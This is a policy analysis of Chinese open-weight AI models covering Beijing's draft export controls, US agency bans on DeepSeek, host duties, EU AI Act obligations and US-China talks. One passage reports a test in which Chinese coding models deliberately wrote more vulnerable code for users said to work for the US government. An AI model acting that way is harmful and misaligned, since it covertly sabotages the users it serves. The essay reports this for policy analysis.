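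The same power could be useful in disputes with other countries. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue as a collection of technologies for which the rest of the world depends on China. The 2020 addition set a precedent by giving Beijing a say in whether TikTok's owner could sell the app's algorithm. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, quoted in KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026), sees the draft as a response to Western restrictions on important technologies. In June, the US Commerce Department had asked Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its strongest models, though it later lifted the restriction.

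Chinese analysts describe a more modest motive in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, a report in the state-run Global Times. They present the draft as a routine update now that China exports more technology of its own. The catalogue has changed several times since 2001, but the interim registration and the attention to large models are new, so the package is not entirely routine.

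Open weights are a poor tool for putting pressure on one country, however. Anyone can download a published model, so Beijing can't withhold it from Americans without withholding it from everyone else, including the developing countries it has promised to help. Licences for private transfers are much easier to target. The ministry has already promised to ease exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. If officials came to care most about putting pressure on particular countries, they would have reason to prefer closed models that they could license country by country.

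The third reading is selective openness, in which companies publish some models and keep others private. This best describes what they are doing now. Alibaba published a small Qwen4 model three weeks after launching the closed flagship. Moonshot published its flagship but asks large hosts for a share of the revenue. ByteDance keeps most of its best work in its own apps. These choices fit each company's business fairly closely, and most of them were made before Announcement 48.

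The evidence so far suggests that companies decide which models to publish, while the ministries are building a system that would let them overrule those decisions. Nothing public shows that the ministries have refused a release yet. The case for expecting a general closure is weak, but it rests on a draft that officials can still change.

The final catalogue will be the first real test. If it drops the automatic licence for open releases, or adds long security reviews to it, companies will be much more likely to keep their strongest models closed. If the licence survives, the next test will be how long companies wait to release weights. A twelve-day wait was normal in November, and MiniMax M4, which is clearly large enough to exceed the threshold, will show whether that is still true after the consultation.

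A refusal to allow a release would also be informative, especially if officials gave a reason. Blocking one model with unusual hacking ability while allowing others would suggest a security review, whereas bargaining would be the more likely explanation if officials blocked several ordinary models during a trade dispute.

If a company stops releasing its strongest models, its own explanation may not reveal whether the government was responsible, because a company under official pressure could easily blame its business plan. The behaviour of different kinds of company is harder to disguise. Alibaba can gain from closing its best models, so another closed Qwen flagship would be weak evidence of government pressure. Moonshot and MiniMax have less to gain, because they have fewer chips, no large cloud business and a greater need for outside hosts. If both stopped publishing weights at about the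 same time, while still short of computing power, government pressure would be the more likely explanation.

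## What can other governments do once weights are public?

In June 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, a decision covered in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The government could do this because Anthropic is an American company and controls who uses its closed models. No government can do the same to Kimi K3, because people around the world have copies of its weights.

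Governments outside China can still restrict who uses Chinese open-weight models, regulate the companies that host them and prepare for the attacks the models make easier. They can also try to influence what Chinese developers release next. So far they have mostly restricted use by their own agencies, which is the easiest step and does the least to reduce misuse.

### Banning use

The broadest American ban so far covers one developer, DeepSeek, and applies only to civilian federal agencies. On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered those agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). The order became public in October. It doesn't cover national security systems, but a Pentagon agency had started blocking DeepSeek in January 2025, according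 to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*.

The order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's models. An agency may therefore have to remove a contractor's program even if it runs the weights on American servers and sends nothing to China. Most of the reasons DHS gave don't apply to such a program, because they concern DeepSeek's servers in China, the data its service collects and the flaws in its iPhone app. Only one reason clearly applies, a warning that the models themselves might contain malware or other weaknesses.

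*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, an American free-market think tank, cites some newer evidence for that worry. In a June 2026 test by the consultancy Booz Allen, three of the four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. One public attempt to repeat CrowdStrike's similar finding about DeepSeek did not reproduce it, so this result needs independent confirmation too. If it is right, a ban on DeepSeek alone is too narrow, because Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder showed the largest reported effect.

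Members of Congress have proposed wider bans. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill from June 2025, would keep AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea out of federal agencies, with some exceptions. Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's AI Capabilities from China Act, from January 2025, would prohibit imports of Chinese AI technology, which might make it illegal to download Qwen. People in the United States can still download and run DeepSeek's models privately, according to TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*.

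After K3's release, some officials reportedly considered stopping American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. Over 200 start-ups wrote to the administration to oppose a ban, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Their worry about cost is easy to illustrate. At the prices in July, a company that generated a billion tokens a month would pay:

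1,000 × $15 = $15,000 with K3, or 1,000 × $50 = $50,000 with Claude Fable

Many could switch to a cheaper American model, so the real cost of a ban would usually be lower. Researchers would have more trouble finding a substitute. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026)).

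A ban on business use of these models could keep biased answers or hidden behaviour out of products that law-abiding companies sell. It would do little to prevent the models from being used for hacking or biological weapons, because criminals would ignore it.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested the milder measure of making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to 虎嗅网's *微软等25家机构联名公开信支持开放权重AI模型* (2026). This would create some paperwork, but it would give officials information that download counts don't provide. Meinhardt and colleagues want policy to be based on this kind of detailed knowledge of how organisations use the models.

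### Duties on hosting companies

Few people have the machines to run K3, so a government could reach most K3 users by requiring hosts to check identities, filter requests and monitor use. Hosts control part of the system around a model, and Avijit Ghosh, who works on policy at Hugging Face, says safety increasingly depends on that whole system, including what an agent has permission to do (Hall (2026), in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*).

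No government seems to have imposed safety duties specifically on hosts of open-weight models. The closest American attempt came in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report some large training runs. The proposal concerned rented computers, which also matter for open-weight models because someone who rents a bare machine can run K3 on it without the cloud company seeing any of the requests.

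The effect would depend on how many users moved elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse K3, of whom 900 use ordinary hosts and 100 rent their own machines. If the new duties stop 80 per cent of those using hosts, the number left is:

900 × 0.2 + 100 = 280

If half of the 900 move to a host in a country without such rules, it is:

450 × 0.2 + 450 + 100 = 640

Allied governments would therefore gain a lot by adopting similar rules. The rules still wouldn't reach small models on home computers or spy agencies with their own data centres. Strict filters can also block defenders, as they did at Hugging Face, so hosts would need a quick way to let verified security teams past them.

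### Testing before release

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary programme in which companies submit their most advanced models for government review. White House officials told American AI companies at a closed meeting on 4 August that the programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg (The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*). Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that American open-weight models are exempt too.

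The White House had still not published the framework when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September 2026, so outsiders could not check the wording or the reasons.

The exemption changes little for Chinese models. The programme is voluntary even for American companies, and CAISI can test published weights without the developer's permission. It can also test some models before their weights are published, as it did with K3, but it cannot delay their release.

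The exemption matters more for American developers, because Congress could give their government the power to stop them from publishing a dangerous model. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, opposes a "regulatory regime" because he says it would hold back the industry and become obsolete within days. Bessent has proposed an independent body, modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers, in which companies would have a large say.

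CAISI would also need money and independence to take on a larger role. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, and that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. CAISI published results for GLM-5.2 and K3 in July, so the stop was either brief or partial.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act, unlike the American programme, is binding and covers foreign developers that offer a general-purpose model in Europe. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also put a model below that threshold in this category because of its capabilities. Openly licensed models get several exemptions, but lose them if they pose systemic risk.

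| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Exempt | Required |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Exempt | Required |
| Copyright policy and summary of training data | Required | Required |
| Risk assessment, adversarial testing and incident reports | Not required | Required |

The threshold is a tenth of the one in China's draft export controls, and some Chinese models have probably crossed it. Epoch AI's estimate for the largest Chinese training runs is about 2 × 10²⁵. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, K3 would reach the threshold after training on:

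10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104,000,000,000) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it used, but 16 trillion tokens is a plausible amount for a model of this size. K3 may not qualify for the exemptions anyway. The Commission's guidelines from July 2025 don't count a licence as open if it requires some commercial users to get a separate licence, and Moonshot requires this of large hosts.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It doesn't appear to have announced a case against a Chinese developer. European action against DeepSeek has mainly concerned its app, which Italy's data protection authority blocked in January 2025.

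In an extreme case, the Commission could order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. Hosting companies would probably comply, but people who already had the weights could keep using them. The rules therefore put more pressure on a company like Alibaba, which wants European cloud customers, than on a laboratory that publishes weights but sells nothing in Europe.

### Supporting open models at home

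A government can help its own developers offer better models instead of restricting Chinese ones. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, says open models have geostrategic value because they could become standards in business and research. The plan leaves the decision to release weights to developers. It promises to help start-ups and universities get computing power, and to encourage small businesses to adopt open models. It also asks CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

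A year later, a group of companies urged Washington to continue in this direction in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. They asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. They acknowledged that developers lose control of released weights, but argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability, and that outsiders can find and fix more problems in a model they can examine.

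The letter had 25 signatories at first, including Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and IBM. Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed. OpenAI and Google soon did, and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon but not Anthropic.

Many signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. NVIDIA sells more chips when more companies run their own models, as Shepard (2026) points out in Fortune, and Microsoft and Amazon sell hosting. Support is also slightly narrower than the number of names implies because, as 虎嗅网 noticed, a lobbying group signed alongside the two investment firms that founded it.

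The same article criticises the comparison with open-source software. A programmer can read source code and see what it does, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. The signatories' point about testing is sounder, because more people can test an open model and look inside it while it runs. They still may not find a problem before an attacker exploits it.

### Anthropic's position and the replies

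Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models, and called those without dangerous abilities a public good. His main worry is that China or another authoritarian state will build more powerful AI than the United States does and use it for military dominance or repression. He argues that publishing weights makes no difference to that danger, because the state could use a secret model. His second worry is misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He thinks open models may be riskier here because nobody can monitor or withdraw them.

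Amodei recommends keeping advanced chips from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disputes the letter's claim that wide access favours defenders. He fears a model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a defence could take years.

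David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has warned that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. The Next Web reported that Kai-Fu Lee said the companies missing from the letter were more interesting than those that signed it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but thinks restrictions could favour large AI companies and wouldn't stop sophisticated attackers.

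Anthropic does have a commercial interest in these policies. Chip controls and action against distillation would hold back its competitors, and a large company can afford mandatory tests more easily than a start-up can. Amodei would exempt less capable models, which would partly solve that last problem. The commercial interest doesn't refute his point about biology, and the letter's signatories don't answer it either, since their main example of defence is cybersecurity.

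It is less clear how mandatory testing would work for Moonshot. The United States could bar American cloud companies from hosting a model that hadn't passed, but Moonshot could still publish the weights. Amodei accepts that effective testing would need China's cooperation.

### Antitrust protection in return for open weights

American AI companies want to cooperate against distillation and other security threats, but antitrust law limits agreements between competitors. They have asked Congress for a safe harbour, which would protect certain kinds of cooperation from legal penalties. The Manhattan Institute proposes that any company using this protection be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

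The schedule addresses a weakness of American open releases, which have been occasional, while Qwen users can expect a new version soon. American models could also be safer for the people who build on them. In CAISI's 2025 test, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as any of the DeepSeek models.

The institute says a suitable model must be good enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to expose a company's valuable techniques. It admits that few models would meet all three conditions. The first two conflict most directly in hacking, because GLM-5.3 already builds exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public. An evaluator might be right to reject an American model that beat GLM-5.3 at everything. A model that only matched GLM-5.3 would add less risk, because attackers can already download GLM-5.3, but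 customers would have less reason to switch.

Smaller models are a more promising target. Most of Qwen's downloads are of small models, which are less useful for long attacks and reveal less about a company's best work. OpenAI's gpt-oss, an American release, has been very popular in its size class.

The companies might still refuse the deal. If regular releases cost Anthropic just 1 per cent of its annualised revenue of $65 billion, it would lose:

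$65,000,000,000 × 1% = $650 million a year

The protection would have to be worth at least that much, and companies can already share some security information without it. Congress would also have to define "capable", or a company could meet its obligation by publishing a weak model.

### Strengthening defences first

Better defences protect against attackers whom bans and hosting rules miss, because once a flaw is repaired, attackers can't exploit it with any model. The most capable closed models give defenders a head start of a few months, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing lets selected organisations use that time to find flaws in their software.

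Repairs can easily take longer than the head start. Suppose defenders get a closed model 120 days before attackers can download one like it, and finding and fixing a flaw takes 60 days. A company that installs the update within 30 days is safe a month early. A hospital that takes 180 days is exposed for:

60 + 180 − 120 = 120 days

A government could shorten that period by paying for updates in hospitals and local authorities, or by setting update deadlines for essential services. This costs public money and can interrupt services, but it also protects against human hackers. Much of the work is routine, such as replacing old stolen keys like the ones Vapor Panda's agents used.

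To reduce biological risks, governments can focus on controlling access to materials. The AI Action Plan calls for institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. A language model can't supply the DNA, so screening could stop someone who already has good instructions. Screening works poorly if buyers can order from a supplier in another country that doesn't screen.

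### Would open releases defeat a slowdown?

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to pace their progress, but wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. Open releases make this limit more serious. If American laboratories delayed a dangerous ability for a year and a Chinese company released an open-weight model with it after six months, criminals everywhere could use it. American cloud companies could also sell access to the Chinese model, which would put commercial pressure on the laboratories that had waited.

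The usual reply is that a lead of several months leaves room to slow down for that long. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without one, policymakers can always put off a slowdown until the lead is larger.

If Chinese developers keep improving at the same rate, the remaining lead is roughly:

remaining lead = current lead − (1 − American speed) × duration

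If American laboratories had a six-month lead and worked at half their normal speed, they would still be three months ahead after six months but would have no lead after a year. A four-month lead, as in some hacking tests, would last eight months.

This may be too pessimistic, because Chinese progress partly depends on American progress. Developers that train on Claude's answers would have fewer new abilities to copy if Claude stopped improving. Qian also argues that China's large electricity supply can't make up for its shortage of advanced chips, and that its laboratories have trouble recruiting from the United States. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

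However, the real lag could be smaller than the public one, since a Chinese company may have a stronger model that it hasn't released. Analysts also disagree about whether the lag is growing. In May CAISI reported that it was, whereas an independent index showed it holding fairly steady, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

Open releases limit how long American companies can usefully slow down alone. A slowdown of a few months might still give them enough time to repair known flaws or investigate an accident, but it would be far too short for slow work such as developing vaccines. A longer slowdown would need some agreement with China.

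### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, and neither quoted passage mentions open weights.

Bessent came closest to the subject on 10 November, when he said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). That could include open-weight models, but sharing testing methods falls well short of agreeing on what not to publish.

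Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Published accounts of the meeting mention no agreement on open weights. On the same day, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December.

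China and the United States could make a narrow but useful agreement to test large models before their weights are public, and to hold back any that would give a beginner substantial help with a biological weapon. China has a reason to accept this, since a pandemic would harm it too. China's proposed export licences would give its officials a way to enforce the limit, while the United States would need new rules for its open models.

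Each government could partly check the other's compliance by testing its published weights, which it could not do with a secret military model. But a test after publication would detect a violation too late to reverse it, so the governments would also have to trust each other's pre-release tests. Sharing those tests is also risky, because a detailed test for dangerous biology can reveal what an attacker needs to know.

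A limit on hacking ability would be harder to agree on. Both countries' security services use hacking tools, and much of the skill that makes a model good at hacking also makes it valuable for programming. Xi has also made open models part of his appeal to developing countries, most recently by proposing an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. He would probably resist any threshold that stopped Chinese companies from publishing their best models while American companies kept selling access to theirs.
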